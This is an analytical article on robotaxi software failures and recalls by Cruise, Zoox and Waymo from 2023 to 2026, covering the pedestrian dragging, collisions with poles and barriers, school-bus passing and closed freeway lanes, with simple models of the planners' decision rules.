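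The robotaxi had reached a stable stop 1.78 seconds after impact, in the outermost lane, where its pullover was supposed to end. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the location and searched for another. An error like this would normally add a few metres of unnecessary driving. Quinn Emanuel reports that Cruise's cars would search for a place to stop for up to 100 feet or one full block.

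The car waited about a twentieth of a second before moving. It had contacted Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona, and staff there were connected within five seconds, by which time the car was already dragging the pedestrian. Cruise's cars could ask the staff for advice, but the software did not have to wait for an answer after hitting someone.

A stopped car in a traffic lane can delay an ambulance or cause a second crash, which was a reason to move it quickly. San Francisco's emergency services had filed dozens of complaints about robotaxis blocking roads and getting in their way. Koopman suspects that these complaints influenced the design, though this does not appear in the redacted reports. But the risks from a stopped car grow over minutes, and a short wait for a remote operator would have added little to them. Koopman recommends that no car move after a collision until the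 system has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who may be under the car.

### What the car could detect under itself

The robotaxi's sensors poorly covered the space beneath and immediately around the car, but a wide-angle camera on the left side captured the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Koopman infers that Cruise had not trained the software on pictures of legs sticking out from under a vehicle.

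There was also mechanical evidence that she was under the car. The anti-lock brakes activated as the front wheel went over her, and later one wheel spun against her body and set off the traction control. A human driver would connect these events with the pedestrian hit a few feet away and the impact on the bumper, and realize that she was trapped. Cruise's software had no category for a person trapped under the car, so it could not use these facts as evidence of one.

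The car stopped because it misdiagnosed the problem. As it dragged the pedestrian, its left rear wheel began turning at a different speed from the others. According to Luu's blog notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the car's systems flagged this as a failed wheel speed sensor. At 5.8 seconds the software entered a degraded state that Cruise had designed for equipment faults, though no equipment had failed. The car took another three seconds to come to rest, with a rear tyre on her legs. Had the wheels kept turning at the same speed, the car might have gone on for the full 100 feet.

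### The dispute over foreseeability

Cruise's leaders treated the crash as a freak event. When the company's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, chief executive Kyle Vogt and his chief operating officer said no, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Staff prepared an answer for NHTSA arguing that nobody could reasonably expect another car to hit a pedestrian and send her over its roof into the robotaxi's lane.

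The best-known phrase from these discussions is "insane hypothetical". Koopman reads it as a comment on how impractical it would be to track a pedestrian through such an impact. The messages that Luu transcribed suggest that Cruise executives were instead dismissing collisions between other road users, a category the software lacked. Cruise's vice president of global government affairs and its deputy general counsel used the phrase after a meeting with the DMV, while complaining that officials expected the car to anticipate such collisions.

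Koopman replies that pedestrians being hit and thrown into other lanes is "quite foreseeable". How foreseeable the crash seems depends largely on how narrowly one describes it. Many engineers would list a person stranded between lanes with a car coming at them as a hazard, but few would list a woman carried on a Nissan for 1.7 seconds and then dropped 21 feet ahead of their car. Koopman notes that she might also have seen the Nissan and run back in front of the robotaxi. Slowing down would have helped in either case. Designers can prepare for the broad situation without predicting the details, whether or not a court would call the crash foreseeable.

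Rarity is a much weaker defence of what the car did after the impact. Cruise had foreseen that its cars would sometimes hit pedestrians and had written a protocol for such collisions, and a person under the car is a fairly obvious result of one. Exponent, which was otherwise sympathetic to the robotaxi, accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. When Cruise met NHTSA the next morning, it had not yet told the regulators that its car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. Someone at the meeting said that moving was the last thing you would want to do in that situation. Participants disagree about whether the speaker was a Cruise manager or a regulator, but they remember both sides agreeing.

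### The recall and the end of the service

On November 2, 2023, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect as pulling over when the car should stay put, which could happen after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in its path. Cruise updated the collision detection system and said that a car with the new software would have remained stationary on October 2.

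Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with the old software once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have between 2 and 20 such collisions, on average, in 200 million miles. Koopman adds that road deaths are commonly counted per 100 million miles, so a very infrequent event can still matter a great deal to safety. Cruise made the estimate in about three weeks by searching old driving data and running simulations of similar situations. It could presumably have done much the same work before the crash if somebody had asked what the car would do with a person lying against its bumper, but it is not clear from the public reports whether anyone did.

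The recall covered only the car's behaviour after a collision. Cruise did not claim that the update would make its cars slow down when two other road users were about to collide, or brake sooner for a person landing in their lane. Since October 16, NHTSA had been investigating the wider question of whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. It reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, and found that the car had taken some avoiding action in all five. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and Cruise having ceased business and no longer having driving software on public roads (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

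More than 100 Cruise employees knew by the morning after the crash that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but the company did not point this out in its first meetings with regulators. It relied instead on a video, which some of the regulators probably never saw in full because of connection problems. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide two days later. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff. The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

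In 2025, another company, Zoox, reported a related weakness in its robotaxis. *Amazon’s Zoox Issues Second Software Recall This Month After San Francisco Crash* (Singh, 2025) describes how an electric scooter hit an empty Zoox robotaxi that was turning at low speed. The rider fell beside the car, which continued its turn and then stopped without touching the rider again. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox acknowledged that a stopped or very slow car could, in rare cases, lose track of a person lying next to it and drive off. The recall covered 270 vehicles, according to NBC Miami.

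## Waymo's recalls over a towed truck, poles, chains and gates

Between February 2024 and May 2025, Waymo filed three recalls because its robotaxis had driven into a towed pickup truck, a utility pole, and chains and gates. None of these collisions injured anyone. Each time, Waymo had already updated the software in every affected car before it filed, so the recall mainly put the defect on record. All three filings list the cause of the defect as "not reported". They contain no second-by-second logs like those from Tempe and San Francisco, so readers have to infer the assumptions built into the software from the conditions under which it failed.

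### A pickup towed backwards

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to the right. A Waymo car approached from behind in that lane, and its front left side hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) notes that neither car had riders.

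The defect depended on the angle of the pickup's wheels. Because the pickup faced backwards, its rearmost axle was the one that steers, and its wheels pointed well to one side. The geometry of towing explains why this matters. If a trailer's wheels point straight ahead, a small angle θ between the trailer and its direction of travel shrinks with the distance x that it covers:

dθ/dx ≈ −θ / L

where L is the distance from the hitch to the trailing axle. The angle falls by almost two-thirds over each length L, so an ordinary trailer swings back into line within a few of its own lengths. If the wheels are turned by an angle δ, the equation becomes dθ/dx ≈ −(θ − δ) / L. The trailer then settles at the angle δ and stays there. With a 3.5-metre wheelbase and wheels turned 20 degrees (an invented figure), the trailing axle would run about 1.2 metres off to one side for as long as the tow truck drove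 straight.

Waymo blames a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion wrongly. Waymo does not say what the software predicted, but two guesses would fit. The software may have predicted that the pickup would go where its body pointed, since a vehicle angled across two lanes is usually changing lanes. Or it may have predicted that the pickup would swing back behind the tow truck, as a normal trailer would. Under either prediction, the travel lane would soon be clear, so the planner would have been unlikely to slow down. Extending the pickup's recent movement would have given the right prediction. Uber's software apparently made a similar mistake in Tempe.

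Waymo called such a combination of vehicles "exceptionally rare", but its rarity doesn't show how Waymo's cars behave when they meet one. Two Waymo cars hit this pickup within minutes of each other, although others may have passed it safely. Waymo began installing a fix nine days later and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by January 12, 2024.

In May 2024, someone filmed a Waymo car in Phoenix repeatedly leaving its lane while it followed a towed tree. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) lists this among 31 incidents. The following month, NHTSA asked in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) how the system accounts for normally stationary objects that it detects as moving, such as things on a trailer. The tree and the pickup may have caused different errors, but both were being towed, so they moved differently from what their categories would suggest. An ontology with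 the relation "towed by" could let the software predict a towed object's path from the tow vehicle's.

### A utility pole in an alley

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car on its way to a passenger in Phoenix pulled over in an alley and hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole* (Wessling, 2024) reports that poles lined both sides of the alley, level with the road surface rather than on a kerb, and that yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles.

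Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covered 672 vehicles, lists four conditions for such a collision. One involves a "damage score" that the car's perception system assigns to an object. The report does not define the term, but the score presumably estimates how much harm hitting the object would do. The third column of the table is inference.

| | Condition | What normally prevents it | What Waymo changed |
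|---|---|---|---|
| E | The pole is within the road's boundaries, and the map has no hard edge between it and the drivable surface | A kerb, which appears on the map as a hard edge | Added hard edges near poles |
| D | The perception system gives the pole a low damage score | A high score for solid objects | Updated the software |
| P | The pole is in the car's intended path | Driving down the middle of the road | Nothing |
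| N | No other object near the pole would make the car react | A bin or parked car beside the pole | Nothing |

The list is a logical conjunction, a statement that is true only if all of its parts are true. With ∧ standing for "and", a collision could happen if

E ∧ D ∧ P ∧ N.

Making any one condition false prevents the collision. The map update makes E false, but only where Waymo's mappers have drawn an edge. The software update should make D false for any pole, mapped or not. In its filing, Waymo says only that this update improves the response to poles and similar permanent objects. Wessling states more specifically that it corrects the low damage score.

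Conditions E and D together suggest an assumption that anything solid enough to matter will have a hard edge in front of it, so whatever stands on the drivable surface is either a road user or fairly harmless. This is an inference, since Waymo does not state such a rule. The assumption would hold on most city streets, where kerbs separate the poles from the traffic, but it failed in an alley without kerbs. Part of the assumption may have been written down. Waymo says the map updates were meant to ensure that the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles, which implies that the mappers already had a rule about hard edges. The car's reliance on that rule to avoid hitting poles may not have been recorded.

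Koopman, in *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), denies that there was a mapping error. He argues that the whole surface of the alley is drivable except where a pole stands, so the map change is only a workaround. In his account, the car correctly identified the utility pole, but its software treated hitting any utility pole as acceptable. He speculates that each type of object has an "OK to hit?" attribute and that someone set it wrongly for poles. Waymo's wording about specifications makes it hard to rule out a mapping error completely. The filing also allows other explanations of the low score, such as a trained model that misjudged this particular pole. But Koopman is right that a car should avoid any pole, whether or not the map has a line in front of it.

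If Koopman is also right that the error applied to all poles, it could have gone unnoticed for a long time because the other three conditions seldom occurred together. He bets that the car could drive down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the pullover exposed the fault. Four yes-or-no conditions give 16 combinations, and only one allows the collision. Testers who start with all four conditions false and then make only one true at a time will try five combinations and miss the dangerous one. Waymo might have done better to search its recordings for objects that had a low damage score but stood in the same place on every drive, since something that has not moved for months is unlikely to be a plastic bag.

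### Chains and gates

The third recall, described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covered 1,212 vehicles and addressed collisions with "chains, gates, and other gate-like roadway barriers". Waymo reported 16 such collisions in the filing. NHTSA had cited seven from between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told the agency about nine more between February and December 2024.

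NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, after 22 reports of Waymo cars hitting things or apparently breaking traffic laws. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), the reports included 17 collisions, some with gates, chains and parked vehicles. In its first letter to Waymo, the agency wrote that several incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

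Waymo said in the recall filing that it had already identified these barriers as something to improve and was working on updates when the investigation began. It released the main fix in a software update on November 7, 2024, which reached the whole fleet by December 26. Waymo claims that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. The last of the 16 collisions happened on December 11, during the rollout, and Waymo does not say which software version that car was running.

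Waymo released its first fixes for the towed truck and the pole within nine days of the collisions. For barriers, almost two years passed between the first listed collision and the November release. Barriers may be a harder problem, or each collision may have looked too minor to be urgent until someone counted them together.

Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system detected the barriers or how it responded after detecting them. Chains are hard to detect partly because they are thin. If a lidar's beams are 0.1 degrees apart (an illustrative figure), they are about 5 centimetres apart at 30 metres, and most will pass above or below a chain. The map may also omit a chain that an owner hangs across an entrance at night and takes down in the morning. NHTSA asked Waymo how it deals with traffic control devices that people move after the company has mapped an area.

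The response is a separate problem, since a human driver stops at a chain mainly because it marks the way as closed. In its second letter, NHTSA counted gates and chains that control traffic on private property as traffic control devices, along with signs and signals. If an ontology records a chain only as a light, narrow object, even an accurate estimate of the damage will do little to make the planner stop. Waymo's filing does not mention damage scores, so it is unclear whether they contributed to these collisions.

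NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025 without further action, citing the pole and barrier recalls (*US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, The Star, 2025). By then the agency had gathered 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury (*Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, from the trade site CarComplaints). Closed roads remained a problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes recalls of all 4,488 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 that partly concerned closed freeway lanes.

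### NHTSA's tally of 1,493 crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that happen within 30 seconds of an ADS being in use. In February 2026, Espeland, a member of NHTSA's staff, presented *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, which breaks down 1,493 of these crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. In 144 of them, about a tenth of the light-vehicle crashes, a light vehicle ran forward into something and no other moving vehicle was involved.

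| What the vehicle hit | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary or other object | 111 | 77% |
| Pedestrian or animal | 21 | 15% |
| Parked vehicle | 12 | 8% |

The stationary and other objects included debris, chains, cables, ropes and automatic gate arms. Some cars also hit speed bumps or scraped their undersides. In nine of the 111 crashes, the ADS was no longer driving at impact.

Espeland cautions that the presentation makes "no safety claims". The tally has no exposure figures, such as miles driven, so it cannot show whether automated cars hit chains more often than people do, or whether the problem is getting better. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies write the reports themselves and must file them before verifying every detail. Until June 16, 2025, the order set no minimum for property damage in ADS crashes, so nearly all of the tally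 dates from a period when companies had to report even scratches.

It is often unclear from the reports whether a car failed to detect an object or detected it and drove on. In one report, reproduced on the tracking site Platform Aeronaut as *NHTSA SGO crash report*, Waymo wrote that its car "made contact with cardboard debris" and was damaged. In another on the same site, a car in Phoenix hit a white object less than 12 inches high in the middle of its lane. Neither narrative describes how the software classified the object.

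*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supplies some of the missing exposure data. It compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas, using reports of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and the mileage that Waymo publishes. The researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. In about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had four such single-vehicle crashes, a rate 85 percent below that of human drivers. Only one was a collision with a fixed object, compared with the six or seven expected at the human rate. The confidence interval for that comparison runs from 0.02 to 1.09 times the human rate, so it just includes no difference.

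The study's findings on serious crashes are reassuring, but it provides little evidence about collisions with chains and gates. Teoh and colleagues excluded incidents away from public roads, including those in parking lots, where many barriers stand. They also did not count running over small debris or being struck by a parking gate's arm as a crash. Dividing the 16 barrier collisions in Waymo's recall by the same 50 million miles gives a rough rate of one per 3 million miles, if the list is complete and every car was driverless. The study has no comparable figure for human drivers, who rarely report driving into a chain.

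### Braking for a plastic bag

The likely purpose of a damage score is to let a car drive through harmless things. A car that brakes hard for every plastic bag or leaf is dangerous too, because somebody may run into it from behind. Suppose the software has detected something in the lane and estimates a probability q that it is solid. If hitting a solid object would do harm H, and braking is expected to do harm C, then braking is the better choice when

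q × H > C, or q > C / H.

With invented values of 1,000 for H and 5 for C, the car should brake if there is more than a 0.5 percent chance that the object is solid. If a motorcyclist is following closely and C rises to 50, the threshold becomes 5 percent. The car may therefore need to respond differently to the same bag depending on the traffic behind, even when the bag's damage score stays the same.

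Two other companies' recalls suggest that needless braking hurts people. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions partly to hard braking by Zoox's cars. All four involved vulnerable road users, a group that includes pedestrians and cyclists, and three caused injuries. Zoox acknowledged that its software may have "reacted over-cautiously". In a similar investigation, NHTSA found that Cruise's cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured vulnerable road users. Cruise listed a mistaken response to a perceived risk ahead as one of the causes. Cruise (2024) disagreed with the agency's conclusion but filed a recall to resolve the matter, and identified eight collisions that might be related. None of these accounts mentions bags or leaves, so they don't show how often light debris causes needless braking.

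The automated vehicle was the one struck in 97 percent of the 446 rear-end crashes in NHTSA's tally, but most of these crashes probably have little to do with false alarms. Wiacek (2026) found in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* that 78 percent of the driverless vehicles struck this way had already stopped, often at a red light or in a traffic jam, and only 9 percent were slowing down. Some of the stopped vehicles may have braked abruptly just beforehand.

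Misjudging debris as harmless can also cause harm. One of the reports Espeland quotes describes debris that lodged in a car's wheel well and caught fire as the car drove on. A single label such as "debris" covers both objects a car can safely drive over and objects that can disable it.

The trade-off does not justify the collision with the utility pole. At 8 mph in an alley, with no other road users involved, stopping or steering around the pole would have had almost no downside, so even a low damage estimate should have made the car avoid it. The planner may have ignored any object whose score fell below a cutoff. The fourth condition in Waymo's filing fits this explanation because it distinguishes the pole from objects that the car "would react to and avoid". A planner without such a cutoff could still drive over a leaf when braking was risky and steer around it when the road was empty.

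On faster roads, much depends on how early the car responds. A car travelling at 44 mph and braking gently, at 2 m/s², needs about 97 metres to stop. If it starts to slow before it has identified an object ahead, its sensors have more time to identify the object and the driver behind has more time to react. The car can speed up again if the object turns out to be a bag.

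## Waymo's recalls over school buses, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls over failures to handle temporary traffic rules. Drivers must wait when a school bus stops and extends its stop arm, cones can close a freeway lane overnight, and a police officer's raised hand overrides a green light. An automated car's map and object labels may stay correct through all of these changes, but the car also has to represent the temporary rule, rank it against its other rules and determine when it ends.

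### A bus that is also a stop signal

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the first recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. Cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus would set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still extended. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

The software had identified the buses correctly, but Waymo had also designed it to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which included public buses and school buses. While the car waited for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and would then drive on to clear the way. The ontology gave school buses two roles, as vehicles to stop for and as vehicles not to block, and the rule for the second role outranked the rule for the first.

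Earlier software had the same priority-vehicle features without this result. The behaviour appeared only with a release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. A simple planner that weighs penalties shows how this can happen. Suppose the car drives on when

p × I > B

where p is the estimated probability that the car is blocking a priority vehicle, I is the penalty for blocking one, and B is the penalty for passing a stopped school bus. With invented values of 150 for I and 90 for B, the car moves once p exceeds 60 percent. If the old prediction method typically gave 20 percent beside a loading bus and the new one gives 70 percent, the car starts passing school buses even though nobody has touched the school-bus rule. Waymo has not published its actual method, which may work differently. In any case, the older design seems to have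 relied on an unstated assumption that the prediction software would not mistake a loading bus for one that was trying to get past.

Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and on September 22 Waymo's field monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Engineers found the cause in October, and the fix reached every car between November 5 and 17. Waymo might have caught the problem before the release by replaying recorded school-bus stops through the new software and flagging every run in which the car moved before the stop arm retracted. This check doesn't require anyone to guess why the car might move, so it can expose unforeseen conflicts between rules.

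### Incidents after the school-bus fix

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had worked. Most of the school-bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said every car had the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta documented six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

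Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has received no citations since March.

Without the total, "most" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the period after the fix is much longer. The first known event came 56 days before the end of the rollout, and the query came 354 days after it. If NHTSA's incidents span both periods, the daily rate could have fallen by as much as 84 percent and still left a majority after the fix. If the incidents stopped when the citations did, at the end of March, the later period is only 134 days, and a majority in it means the daily rate fell by no more than about 58 percent. Neither estimate allows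 for fleet growth, which would make the improvement per car somewhat larger, or for school holidays, which would make the improvement per school day smaller.

Publicity may also have raised the number of reports, since schools that have caught one robotaxi passing a bus are likely to watch for others. Fleet growth and closer attention can explain how many incidents reached NHTSA, but not why any Waymo car was still passing stopped school buses. A more useful figure would be the number of illegal passes per thousand stopped school buses the cars encountered, before and after the fix. Waymo could presumably calculate this from its logs.

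The cause of the later incidents is not public. Waymo said its remedy ensured that the software no longer ranked getting out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus. That corrects the order of those two rules, but a car might still pass a bus because it failed to detect the stop arm or because some other rule outranked the duty to wait. The update also included other improvements around school buses, but they were apparently not enough to prevent the later incidents.

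### Ramp signs in Phoenix and cones in the Bay Area

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

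The recall that followed covered 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed because they failed to recognise the zone, because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* notes that no injuries or deaths were reported.

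Waymo says its cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closures. The planner therefore lacked the category, either because the software had no suitable label for the signs or because it failed to apply one. For the Bay Area, Waymo gives both reasons, joined by "and/or", and does not name the other hazards. One possibility is a slow vehicle ahead, with a gap between two cones that looked like a clear way around it. The software might then have recognised the cones and still ranked driving between them above staying behind the vehicle.

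The logs should help separate the two causes. If the software had labelled the construction zone before the car entered it, the ranking was wrong; if not, recognition failed. But weak recognition and a low priority can have the same effect in a planner that multiplies a penalty by a probability. In an invented example, a construction zone with a penalty of 500 and an estimated probability of 20 percent counts for 100 points, the same as a zone that the software is certain about but that engineers gave a penalty of only 100. More training pictures would correct the weak recognition but not the low penalty.

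Waymo addressed both causes. Between June 16 and 29, it installed software that was better at recognising construction zones and gave them a higher priority. The software also made a car slow down if it detected that it might already be inside one, to limit the harm if the other measures failed. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Freeway driving began to resume on June 25.

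### California's bar on freeway driving

Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn. Rivers, citing the later recall documents, reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

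The next day, by Rivers' account, a Waymo car encountered a traffic break, in which police slow all freeway traffic by driving in front of it. The car tried to overtake the police and went briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked its way. A traffic break is harder to represent than a construction zone because there may be no cones or signs. A car can correctly label a police vehicle and measure its speed without representing that the vehicle has closed the road. Its ordinary rule for a slow vehicle ahead would then be to go around.

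On November 11, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated entries into construction zones despite Waymo's corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The bar will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo replied that the events near the Route 101 construction site involved no injuries or collisions. It also withdrew its cars from freeways in every other market, which the DMV's order did not require. This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had made Waymo stop its freeway rides in California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

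On November 19, Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes. It covered 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo attributed the incidents to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company reported no collisions or injuries. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy and keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

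### An officer out of sight

The same day, Waymo filed a recall over intersections where a person directs traffic. *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Jiemian News (界面新闻), reports that after stopping for an officer's hand signal, a car may enter the intersection without permission. This recall also covered 4,488 vehicles, all running software older than an update dated September 17, 2026.

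The recall followed a collision. According to a Claims Journal report, a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. The report does not mention whether anyone was hurt. Waymo completed the software update on November 6, before filing the recall.

The likely assumption is that a command lasts only as long as the car can detect the person giving it. Cruise's software made a similar error in San Francisco when it stopped accounting for a pedestrian it could no longer track. A better rule keeps the command in memory:

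hold now = (hold a moment ago OR stop signal now) AND NOT release now

Under this rule, the car waits until it is released, for example by the officer waving it on, even if a van passes between them. A rule without memory holds the car only while it detects the stop signal, so the car is free to go as soon as the van blocks its view.

A car that remembers an officer's signal to stop could wait at the intersection long after the officer has left. It needs another way to end the wait, such as asking a remote operator after a set time. The same rule would suit school buses, where the car would be released when the stop arm folds back. In both recalls, Waymo's cars could stop correctly but then move off too soon, so they would have passed a test that ended when they came to rest.

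### A flooded lane

Water can also close a road for a few hours. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the recalled cars "may slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads, which could lead to loss of control. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo listed no injuries.

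The software had a category for this hazard, but its response was too weak. Slowing down is a sensible compromise if the software cannot determine whether the water is a puddle, but it needs to do so before the car enters the water. Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo car had to be pulled out of high water on April 4, which should have served as a warning. Waymo's filing does not list that event.

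As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to avoid sending cars out at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. In effect, this narrowed the cars' operational design domain (ODD), as Waymo would later do with freeways. The restriction protects people immediately, even though the cars still respond to water in the same way. It adds the assumption that Waymo can predict where and when roads will flood.

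### Why the vehicle counts differ

The recalls seem to cover a different fleet every time, mainly because Waymo counted different software and kept adding cars.

| Recall | Vehicles | Software covered | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth generation, from the August 20 release until the November 5 release | Update complete, NHTSA reviewing it |
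| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth generations | Interim limits imposed in April |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth generation, vehicles capable of driverless freeway driving | Update complete, further incidents from October |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generations | No permanent remedy, cars off freeways |
| Hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generations, before the September 17 update | Update complete |

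The June recall excluded the sixth-generation system, which Waymo uses in its newer vans. The November recalls included it, so the increase of 617 vehicles reflects both the addition of those vans and any other changes to the fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that one report gave 3,871 for the November recalls, which probably repeats the June figure by mistake.

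NHTSA's school-bus query covers 2,895 vehicles, 172 fewer than the original recall. Waymo may have retired some cars since then, but neither NHTSA nor Waymo has explained the difference. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) says the query covers nearly three-quarters of Waymo's fleet. That matches the June fleet count of 3,871, which gives 75 percent, but the November count of 4,488 gives 65 percent.

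### Why the freeway fixes did not hold

One explanation is that Waymo fixed the specific failures that were reported but left a wider assumption in place. The best evidence comes from April and May. After cars in Phoenix missed signs at planned closures, Waymo improved the fleet's awareness of closures, but a month later seven cars drove through a line of cones into a closure in the Bay Area. The wider assumption might be that a lane on the map is open unless the software recognises something that closes it. If so, each new kind of sign, cone or police manoeuvre would need its own fix.

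Fixes that reorder rules are limited in a similar way. Twenty rules that can conflict form 190 pairs, so an engineer who settles one pair after an incident leaves the other 189 unchanged. Ranking school buses above everything else would fail if a police officer waved the car past the bus. Waymo's June update covered more than one pair by ranking construction zones above other freeway hazards in general, but its cars still entered closed lanes in October.

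New freeway service explains part of the pattern, because cars encounter few freeway closures until they use freeways regularly. The June recall covered systems produced since March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for years before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. Fleet growth also contributed, since more cars on the same roads will encounter more closures. The fleet in the November recalls was 46 percent larger than the one in the school-bus recall.

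Neither explanation accounts well for the timing of the autumn incidents. Freeway driving resumed on June 25, but the incidents that Rivers takes from the recall documents start on October 1. If that list is complete, and the three cars on November 5 and the three on November 9 count as one occasion each, there were seven occasions. If such occasions had occurred at a steady rate since June 25, the chance that all seven would fall in the last 40 of the 138 days is about 1 in 6,000. Freeway driving would have to have risen very steeply in the autumn to produce this pattern.

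A more plausible cause is a change in September, perhaps a new software release that undid part of the June fix. The school-bus failure began similarly in 2025, when a change to the prediction software made an old rule dangerous. Waymo was rolling out its September 17 release around the time the closed-lane incidents started, but it has not connected the two, and they may be unrelated. More reporting is an unlikely cause, because Waymo owns every car and can find closed-lane entries in its own logs without waiting for a complaint.

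To guard against a narrow patch, Waymo would have to test closures unlike those in the incident reports, with different markings, in different cities and with other hazards nearby. A new release can also introduce faults, so Waymo would have to repeat every old test on each version, even when the changes seem unrelated to school buses or construction.

### A low crash rate and a repeated failure

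Waymo says its cars are much safer than human drivers, with 95 percent fewer serious crashes in its latest comparison, as reported by Rivers. The company calculates this figure itself, but the independent comparison by Teoh and colleagues, which ends in 2024, also favours Waymo on single-vehicle crashes. Some crashes involving Waymo cars have injured people, and federal investigators are looking into a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

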